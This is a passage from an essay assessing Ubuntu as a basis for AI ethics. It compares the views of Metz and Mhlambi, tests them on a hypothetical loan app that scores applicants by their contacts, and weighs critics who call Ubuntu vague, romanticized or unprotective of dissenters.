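A programmer could follow these instructions, so African ethics can evidently be more definite than Yilma's examples suggest. But Metz derives them from values that he finds widespread in sub-Saharan thought, not from his own principle of identity and solidarity. He deliberately leaves open whether dignity comes from relationships or from vital force, a divine energy that many African thinkers believe runs through everything. The chapter is therefore better evidence that African values can guide design than that his principle can.

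It also gives programmers more guidance on what to avoid than on what to build. As Metz acknowledges, Kantians already accept human dignity and self-sacrifice, so the distinctive advice comes from group rights and the priority of family. Giving priority to family works much better in a home than in a government office. Metz observes, while explaining the appeal of utilitarianism, that officials who used public money to favour their families would be clearly unjust. Someone designing welfare software would need to know where loyalty to one's own people stops, which Metz does not explain in the chapter.

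Metz and Mhlambi use Ubuntu for different purposes. Metz wants a moral theory that he can compare with Kant's and the utilitarians', and he tests it on hard cases. Mhlambi is criticizing a social order, and he asks who owns AI, whom its makers left out and how colonial rule made this seem normal. In the hospital example, Metz asks whether the car may hit the pedestrian, whereas Mhlambi would ask who decided how cars should treat pedestrians and whether any pedestrians had a say. The charge of vagueness is more serious for a moral theory than for a social critique, but Mhlambi also offers Ubuntu as a framework for governance, which requires something like Metz's precision.

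### An illustration: the lender and the contact list

A hypothetical case shows how much guidance each approach gives. A woman applies for a loan through a phone app. She has repaid every earlier loan, but the lender's model rejects her because several people in her contact list have defaulted. Suppose the model is accurate, in that applicants with such contacts do default more often.

Computer scientists use "individual fairness" for the rule that a system should treat similar people similarly. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant it would have accepted if she had different friends. The lender has broken the rule if applicants are similar when they have the same income and repayment record, but has followed it if they are similar when they have the same risk of default. The rule is precise only after somebody has decided which facts about a person should count, and the applicant and the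 lender disagree about which ones should.

Mhlambi's three pillars give a clearer case against the lender. The score reduces the applicant to data points taken from her relationships, which violates her dignity. It threatens harmony by giving people a reason to drop friends who fall into debt. Its effect on social progress is less clear, because the model cuts off poor neighbourhoods but may also let the company lend to people with no credit record. Since violating any one pillar is enough, Mhlambi would probably condemn the score however accurate it was. Many other things would also fail a standard this strict, including some that borrowers want.

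On Metz's principle, the lender has treated the applicant's capacity for relationships as a liability. It did not coordinate with her, since she had no say in how it used her contacts, and it showed no concern for how she would manage without the money. But refusing a loan can show solidarity if she could not afford to repay it. The principle therefore counts against how the lender decided more than against the refusal itself. If she were a long-standing customer, she would have a stronger claim to a hearing, because existing ties take priority.

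A lender could also use a relational view to defend the score. If people become who they are through others, the lender might argue, then a borrower's friends are evidence about her, and individualists are wrong to ignore them. Group lending works on a similar idea, with borrowers vouching for each other and sometimes covering each other's debts.

I think this defence fails, but only because of details that are not in the proverb. Members of a lending group choose each other, know the terms and can help a member who is struggling. A contact list may include a plumber and a former employer, and nobody on it agreed to vouch for anyone. Metz can explain the difference, because the contact list lacks the group's coordination and mutual care. Mhlambi could too, but he would have to say more about which relationships deserve protection.

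The approaches differ more in their remedies than in their verdicts. An advocate of individual fairness who counts only the applicant's own conduct would delete the contact data and keep the rest of the model. A lender following Metz might talk to her, offer a smaller loan or let her name people willing to support her. Under Mhlambi's proposals, her community would control whether the lender could have the data.

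### Attempts to put Ubuntu to work

Gwagwa and colleagues want Ubuntu to complement existing codes of AI ethics, not compete with them, by helping people apply principles such as justice and solidarity in places that were ignored when those codes were written. They say that communitarianism can be "a virtue, procedure, and an outcome", a use of the word so broad that it lends some support to Yilma's complaint. They admit that questions remain about how to apply Ubuntu and whether it should replace universal values or reinforce them. Yilma, who criticizes them, agrees that the question of how to apply it is still open.

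Work on healthcare has been more detailed. Lameck Amugongo and Nicola Bidwell co-wrote "Invigorating Ubuntu Ethics in AI for Healthcare" for FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, in 2023. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell set out four principles for building trust: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and design publicity. Design publicity means that developers explain how a system works, why they built it as they did and what values it contains.

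They apply these principles to the ordinary stages of software development and illustrate them with a tool that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers meet at the start to agree on the tool's purpose. Clinicians and communities help decide which data to use, and patients can refuse further use of their records without penalty. The group also chooses the measures of success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. After launch, a committee of all the stakeholders reviews the tool, and the developers can restore an earlier version if an update makes it less accurate.

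This is a good answer to Yilma's question about what a developer should do, although much of it is sound participatory design that a team could adopt without knowing of Ubuntu. Amugongo and colleagues concede that their principles may overlap with others. The most distinctive element is collective consent, in which a community vets a system and each patient also consents. They do not make clear what should happen when a community agrees and a patient objects, or the reverse. The antibiotic tool is also a scenario, not a system they built and tested.

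Mpho Primus, a computational linguist at the University of Johannesburg, announced a forthcoming Ubuntu AI Framework and Scorecard in *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* (2026). Governments could use the Scorecard to judge partnerships and purchases by ownership, skills, data sovereignty, governance, and social and economic impact. The Scorecard is much more definite than an appeal to harmony, because a procurement officer can check whether a contract includes training for local staff. It also addresses the imbalance of power that concerns Mhlambi.

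But the Scorecard, as Primus describes it, mainly measures whether a project builds African capability. The phone lender could be locally owned, train local engineers and store its data in the country, and still reject the woman because of her friends. Primus makes the idea measurable partly by focusing on development, which largely leaves out the relationship between the company and the borrower.

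Neither Gwagwa and colleagues nor Primus reports a trial on a working system, and the antibiotic example is no substitute for one. A useful trial would have two teams build the same product, one using Ubuntu principles and the other using ordinary participatory methods, and compare their decisions. Without such a trial, it is hard to tell whether Ubuntu changes the product or only how its makers explain it.

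### Are "fairness" and "dignity" any clearer?

Defenders of Ubuntu can reply that Western principles also fail the standard Yilma applies to it. Gwagwa and colleagues cite a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who found that AI ethics guidelines were converging on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to implement them. Amugongo and colleagues add that measures of fairness often involve trade-offs between values, which technical work cannot settle. In the lending case, for example, "treat similar people similarly" could support either side.

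"Dignity" is no better defined than Ubuntu. As Metz points out, different philosophers base it on autonomy, a God-given soul, vital force or relationships. They can still agree that nobody should run over a pedestrian to save two passengers. A principle can guide some decisions even when people dispute its basis, and there is no reason to treat Ubuntu differently.

The reply shows that vagueness is a poor reason to exclude Ubuntu while accepting fairness, but Ubuntu is not yet as usable as fairness. Researchers have turned fairness into rival formulas, and companies such as IBM and Google have built toolkits that apply some of them. A developer can choose a formula, calculate the result and defend the choice to a critic who prefers another. People who disagree about Ubuntu have little more to work with than Metz's principle and a few lists of values. The difference exists because Ubuntu has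 received less of this work, and more could narrow it.

Another way to make Ubuntu specific enough, Mhlambi suggests, is to let the people affected decide what it requires. Borrowers, their contacts and the lender might agree, for example, that the app may consider only people who have offered to vouch for an applicant. This rule can't be deduced from the proverb, but a developer could implement it quickly. Mhlambi accepts that reaching such agreements will be slow, and in the interview that the Berkman Klein Center excerpted, he adds that developers should focus on the dignity of everyone the AI affects.

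Requiring consensus burdens some people more than others, however. If everybody must agree, the lender can keep its present model by refusing, and the woman goes without a loan while the talks continue. Delay is much easier to accept before a system is in use than afterwards. A regulator would need the power to suspend the contact score during the talks, and Ubuntu cannot provide that power. When South Africa's communications minister unveiled a draft national AI policy in 2026, Kaveer Beharee, the founder of Ubiquity AI, said in *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa's AI governance landscape?* (Schutters, 2026) that a framework without capable, well-funded enforcement "is not governance – it is theatre".

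## Is Ubuntu romanticized, and whom does it speak for?

Borrowers, neighbours and a lender can negotiate the rules for an app only if they trust each other enough to meet. In *The end of ubuntu*, Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) argued that modern South Africa no longer has the kind of community that Ubuntu needs. The two philosophers were writing about South African public life, seven years before Mhlambi's paper. Yilma has since used their argument against scholars who base AI ethics on Ubuntu, including Mhlambi.

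### "The end of ubuntu"

Matolino and Kwindingwi first criticize Ubuntu on political grounds. After apartheid, they argue, a new black elite promoted Ubuntu to restore the dignity of the black majority and build a shared black identity. The government chose "Batho Pele", or "people first", as its slogan for public services. Matolino and Kwindingwi compare this with earlier projects elsewhere in Africa that promised a return to an authentic African way of living, and say all of them failed. Whoever tells such a "narrative of return" gets to decide what counts as African, which leaves less room for people who see it differently.

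Matolino and Kwindingwi's second complaint is that Ubuntu worked in small, close communities with little division of labour, and that industry and city life have destroyed most of those. They describe a taxi driver in Bloemfontein who drove onto the pavement, knocked a pedestrian down, got out and kicked him while bystanders did nothing. The minister of police went on television to lament the lack of ubuntu, and they ask why the minister expected to find any in that setting.

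Metz (2014), in *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, accepts most of the political complaint but denies that it counts against the philosophy. He notes that the theory of evolution is true even though Social Darwinists misused it. He adds that if philosophers don't influence politicians, their work on Ubuntu does no political harm, and if they do, they can use that influence to attack the misuse. This argument is a bit hasty, because a minister can borrow the prestige of an idea and ignore the argument for it. Metz considers this possibility and replies that a sound theory may be worth a small harm of this sort.

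On the second complaint, Metz points out that the core values Matolino and Kwindingwi list, such as caring, sharing and respect, don't depend on village life. Ubuntu also includes hospitality to strangers, which can't depend on everybody knowing each other. He then suggests modern versions of old practices. Under *letsema*, neighbours went from field to field to bring in each other's harvests. A government could similarly organize builders, book donors and retired volunteers to set up school libraries. Housing for a dozen or so families could surround a play area that all the adults watch. These are proposals for pilot programmes, and Metz offers no evidence that they would work.

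His defence of bureaucracy matters more for automated decisions. An official who treats applicants as numbers shows them little togetherness. But if officials helped the applicants they got on with and neglected the others, the state as a whole would treat its people worse. Impartial rules let a state care for millions of people at once. This argument partly answers a question left open in Metz's chapter on AI, which is where loyalty to one's own people should stop. It also creates a difficulty for Mhlambi's objection to systems that reduce people to data points, because an ordinary benefits form does that too.

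Matolino wrote in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu* (2015) that Metz's reply posed no threat to the original position and that the defence was dogmatic rather than philosophical. According to *Does Chimakonam stand up for Metz's defence of ubuntu*, Cees Maris complained that Matolino and Kwindingwi had offered nothing to put in Ubuntu's place, and himself proposed political liberalism.

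In *Ubuntu, Umuntu and Ubuntu*, Molefe and Muade (2024) dispute the premise that precolonial Africa was a world of small communities, arguing that Great Zimbabwe and the Zulu kingdom were large societies. This weakens the premise without refuting it, because the subjects of a large kingdom may still have spent their lives in villages. Molefe and Muade also report findings by the scholar Christian Gade that complicate the claim that ubuntu is an ancient philosophy. Written sources from the mid-1800s use "ubuntu" for a good quality in a person, and writers began using it for a whole worldview only in the 1990s. The idea may be older than the written record, especially where people passed on their traditions by word of mouth, but the late record does mean that scholars reconstructed much of the philosophy Mhlambi uses quite recently.

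### How far do South Africans practise it?

Yilma gathers evidence that Ubuntu has a weak hold even in South Africa, including frequent attacks on migrants from other African countries. These attacks directly violate Ubuntu if hospitality to strangers is central to it. But they don't show how many South Africans approve of them, and an ideal can be widely held even if some people violate it.

Yilma also notes that the interim constitution of 1993 mentioned ubuntu, and that the drafters of the final one first included it and then took it out. The omission matters less because the Constitutional Court kept using the idea. Several judges relied on ubuntu in *S v Makwanyane*, the 1995 case that abolished the death penalty, although they were interpreting the interim text. In 2004, seven years after the final constitution took effect, the court refused in *Port Elizabeth Municipality v Various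 Occupiers* to let a municipality evict people who had settled on private land. Justice Albie Sachs wrote in that case that ubuntu "suffuses the whole constitutional order". These cases show that ubuntu can help judges reach decisions. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary people live by it, and Matolino and Kwindingwi could reply that judges are an elite too.

The third item, Gade's finding that ubuntu played no significant role in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, is the most damaging. Gade found that the Commission made no conscious attempt to use ubuntu, yet supporters often give it as their main example of Ubuntu at work. Steen called Ubuntu central to the Commission, and an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the process as "an effective incorporation of Ubuntu into national discourse". The law that created the Commission did repeat the interim constitution's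 call for ubuntu, and Tutu, who chaired it, later explained its work in those terms, but Gade's finding concerns what guided the Commission in practice. Until somebody answers that finding, the Commission is a poor precedent for governing AI through Ubuntu.

### Does bad practice refute a good ideal?

Molefe and Muade do not think Ubuntu is romanticized. They say that if South African cities are too violent for kindness to flourish, the politicians who let them become so are to blame, and people should change the cities rather than give up Ubuntu.

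Matolino (2025), in *Ubuntu and Violence*, replies that Ubuntu was a way of organizing a society, never a theory, and that principles that made sense in that society may not appeal to people elsewhere. He argues that harmony is a sensible goal for a village whose members depend on each other, but less so where most people are trying to survive. He lists many reasons why they are, including the 34 protesting miners whom South African police killed in August 2012 and the country's more than 60 murders a day. He also accuses Ubuntu's advocates of assuming that relations are fundamentally good, when many Africans mostly know the state through policemen who want bribes. He writes that his own grandparents lived ubuntu, but that their world has largely gone.

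Matolino is right that harmony can be bad advice, because a motorist who gets on well with a corrupt policeman has probably bribed him. But much of Matolino's evidence shows only that Ubuntu has failed to prevent wars and coups, which human rights have also failed to prevent. People can still use a standard to criticize the police even when it doesn't restrain them.

Mhlambi needs Ubuntu mainly as a standard of this kind, so evidence of bad practice affects his proposals but not his central claim. A community licence for data needs a community that can agree on terms. In a Johannesburg neighbourhood with many recent migrants, somebody would have to decide whether the migrants belong to the community, and the attacks suggest they might be excluded.

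If attacks on migrants don't refute Ubuntu, then by the same reasoning slavery and colonial rule don't refute the Western ideal of the rational person. Mhlambi could answer that colonizers used rationality to justify what they did, while those who attack migrants don't appeal to Ubuntu. This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because Matolino and Kwindingwi's political complaint is that people use ideas of authentic Africanness to exclude others. The objection considerably weakens Mhlambi's historical argument, but not his philosophical argument that reasoning depends on relations.

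### Which Africa?

Mhlambi has described Ubuntu's reach in different ways. In a 2019 talk to librarians, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, he spoke of "the pan-African Ubuntu philosophy". Yilma cites page 12 of the 2020 paper as an admission that Ubuntu is salient exclusively in southern Africa, but other accounts of the paper describe a wider region. The Berkman Klein Center calls the paper's subject a "Sub-Saharan African philosophy", and Wright places Ubuntu in "Sub-Saharan and Southern Africa". "Exclusively" therefore seems too strong as a summary of Mhlambi's view, but these accounts don't support "pan-African" as a description of where people hold the philosophy. Mhlambi may have meant the word politically, as a hope for African unity.

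Another article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute is similarly unclear about how much of Africa shares Ubuntu. A heading calls it "a Universal African Value", but the text below begins, "In Africa, or at least in southern Africa".

Yilma objects that 55 culturally diverse countries can't share one ethic, especially one whose acceptance in its own region is doubtful. Metz's definition of "African" offers one answer. He calls an idea African if it draws on features that have recurred in many sub-Saharan societies over a long time and have been less common elsewhere, and he treats being African as a matter of degree. Ubuntu can then be very African even though millions of Africans have never heard of it. Yilma thinks the appeal to degrees shows confusion, which is unfair because many useful words apply by degree. Yilma's stronger objection is that the definition leaves out about a dozen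 North African members of the African Union. An Egyptian moral tradition would count as only slightly African, however long Egyptians had held it.

Yilma's test for African values is too strict. It requires them to be "unique to communities in the continent", and few Western principles would pass an equivalent test.

A philosophy can be thoroughly African without giving anybody the right to speak for Africans. Mhlambi may recommend Ubuntu to Egyptians or Norwegians on its merits, as Kantians recommend Kant to everyone. But if he offers it as the remedy for Africa's exclusion from AI ethics, Africans with other traditions can fairly say that he has excluded them again. The word "pan-African" invites this complaint, and replacing it with "southern African" would barely weaken his argument.

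In *Against Relationality*, an essay from Stanford, St. Johns (2023) raises a similar question about the West. The essay criticizes Birhane, who presents relational ethics as an alternative to Western rationalism but, St. Johns argues, takes much of her method from Western sources. St. Johns observes that social critics have complained for over a century about the West becoming a mechanized society. The charge of borrowing doesn't fit Mhlambi's 2020 paper, whose main source is Ubuntu, but Mhlambi's history of the rational West says too little about Westerners who objected to rationalism.

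### Harmony and hierarchy

A community may be peaceful because people with grievances have learned to keep quiet. Metz defends Ubuntu but concedes that people have associated it with sexism and conservatism. In his description of *lekgotla*, everyone, "or at least elected elders", talks until they all agree, so the discussion may leave out other members of the community.

Theories of personhood can contain the same hierarchy. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people become persons by living up to their community's expectations. In 2018 the philosopher Nompumelelo Zinhle Manzini argued that this account is gendered, ableist and anti-queer. If a community expects women to marry and have children, for example, it will see a woman who does neither as less of a person, however well she treats other people.

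Mensah and van Wynsberghe's 2025 African feminist critique revises Ubuntu instead of dropping it. This is sensible because the problem is who sets the terms of a relationship, and giving up on relationships wouldn't solve it. A woman who leaves a violent husband usually needs relatives, friends or a shelter to take her in. Metz's plan for shared housing reserves places for such women. A revised Ubuntu needs a way to judge whether a relationship is fair before anyone is told to preserve it.

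This criticism doesn't name Mhlambi, and he has part of an answer. He says that leaders depend on the consent of the people they lead, and he wants developers to include the most disenfranchised from the start. But his proposals mostly protect communities from companies, and he says less about protecting people from their own communities. Suppose a village council of older men licenses a maternity clinic's records to a foreign developer. The village can revoke the licence and shares in the profits, as Mhlambi would wish, but the women whose pregnancies are in the data may never have had a say. Giving each patient a veto would solve this, but it would rely on the individual consent that Mhlambi's relational approach was supposed to improve on.

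### What protects a dissenter?

In his paper, Mhlambi calls Ubuntu a "human rights framework", and human rights matter most to people whose neighbours dislike them. If someone who harms the community can lose personhood, as Mhlambi holds, one can fairly ask what rights that person still has.

Menkiti is the best-known source of the idea that people earn personhood. He wrote in 1984 that it is "not given simply because one is born of human seed", a line that *Artificial Selfhood and Communal Becoming* quotes. In his account of African thought, infants don't yet have personhood, adults can fail to achieve it, and duties to the community come before individual rights.

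The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought this went too far. He agreed that people are social by nature, but argued that they also have reason, a capacity for virtue and the ability to choose, and that the community doesn't create these. They can therefore step back from their community's values and reject some of them. Gyekye called his view moderate communitarianism and gave individual rights a place in it, though he allowed the common good to outweigh them at times. Matolino argued in 2009 that this leaves Gyekye close to Menkiti. Gyekye's solution is also hard for Mhlambi to adopt, because it relies partly on individual reason to protect the dissenter, and Mhlambi wants to stop using individual reason as the measure of a person.

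In a hypothetical case, a woman in a mining town publishes documents showing that a local leader took money from the mine. Most of her neighbours depend on the mine and say she has destroyed the peace. The police ask a phone company for her location data.

Suppose a woman questions her town's values and officials track her in order to silence her. On Menkiti's account, she may have become less of a person in the town's eyes, and she has only secondary rights. Gyekye would say that she was entitled to question the town's values, but he might let the common good count against her. Metz bases dignity on the capacity for communal relationships, which she still has, so the officials wrong her regardless of what the neighbours think.

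Mhlambi could also defend the woman who exposed the leader. He might argue that the leader broke the harmony first and that exposing him was a way of repairing it. But she would have to convince the people who are angry with her of this, while a right is supposed to protect her whether or not they agree.

Metz's approach also has problems. In the *African Human Rights Law Journal*, Metz sets out an objection from the philosopher Anthony Oyowe that his principle cannot both be communitarian and account for human rights. If it accounts for human rights but isn't communitarian, the dispute is mostly about a label, and a regulator who wanted to protect the woman would hardly mind. A harder case is someone with a brain injury so severe that she can no longer care about anybody. Metz has argued elsewhere that beings whom others can care for also have moral status, but he gives them less of it,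 and human rights law makes no such reduction.

Mhlambi's distinction between biological and moral personhood is not enough for a human-rights framework. The woman's membership in the human species is a biological fact, which doesn't by itself establish what the police owe her. Mhlambi needs a moral status that nobody can lose, and Molefe and Muade describe one. They separate *umuntu*, a human being, who has dignity from the start, from *ubuntu*, the virtue that a human being should develop. The Bloemfontein driver showed no ubuntu, but both he and the man he kicked kept their dignity.

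Mhlambi could adopt this without leaving the tradition, but other writers on African ethics make that harder by tying dignity itself to conduct or achievement. *The Intersection Between Kantian Human Dignity and Ubuntu/Hunhu* describes dignity as something that relationships and moral behaviour nurture, which suggests that bad behaviour could diminish it. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, bases dignity on "a normative conception of personhood". If "normative" means that personhood must be earned, the dissenter's dignity is no more secure on this account.

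Mhlambi's own vocabulary offers a solution. His paper says that people who behave badly lack Ubuntu, as Accel AI reports, or that they are "not a person", as Wright reports. Saying that they lack Ubuntu criticizes their conduct without affecting their rights, but "not a person" sounds like a judgment about their status. The judges in *Makwanyane* could not have accepted it in that sense, because the court held that even people guilty of vile crimes keep their rights to life and dignity, and several of its members cited ubuntu in reaching that result. If Mhlambi treated "not a person" as a rebuke with no effect on anyone's rights, his framework would protect the woman in the mining town before her neighbours had forgiven her.
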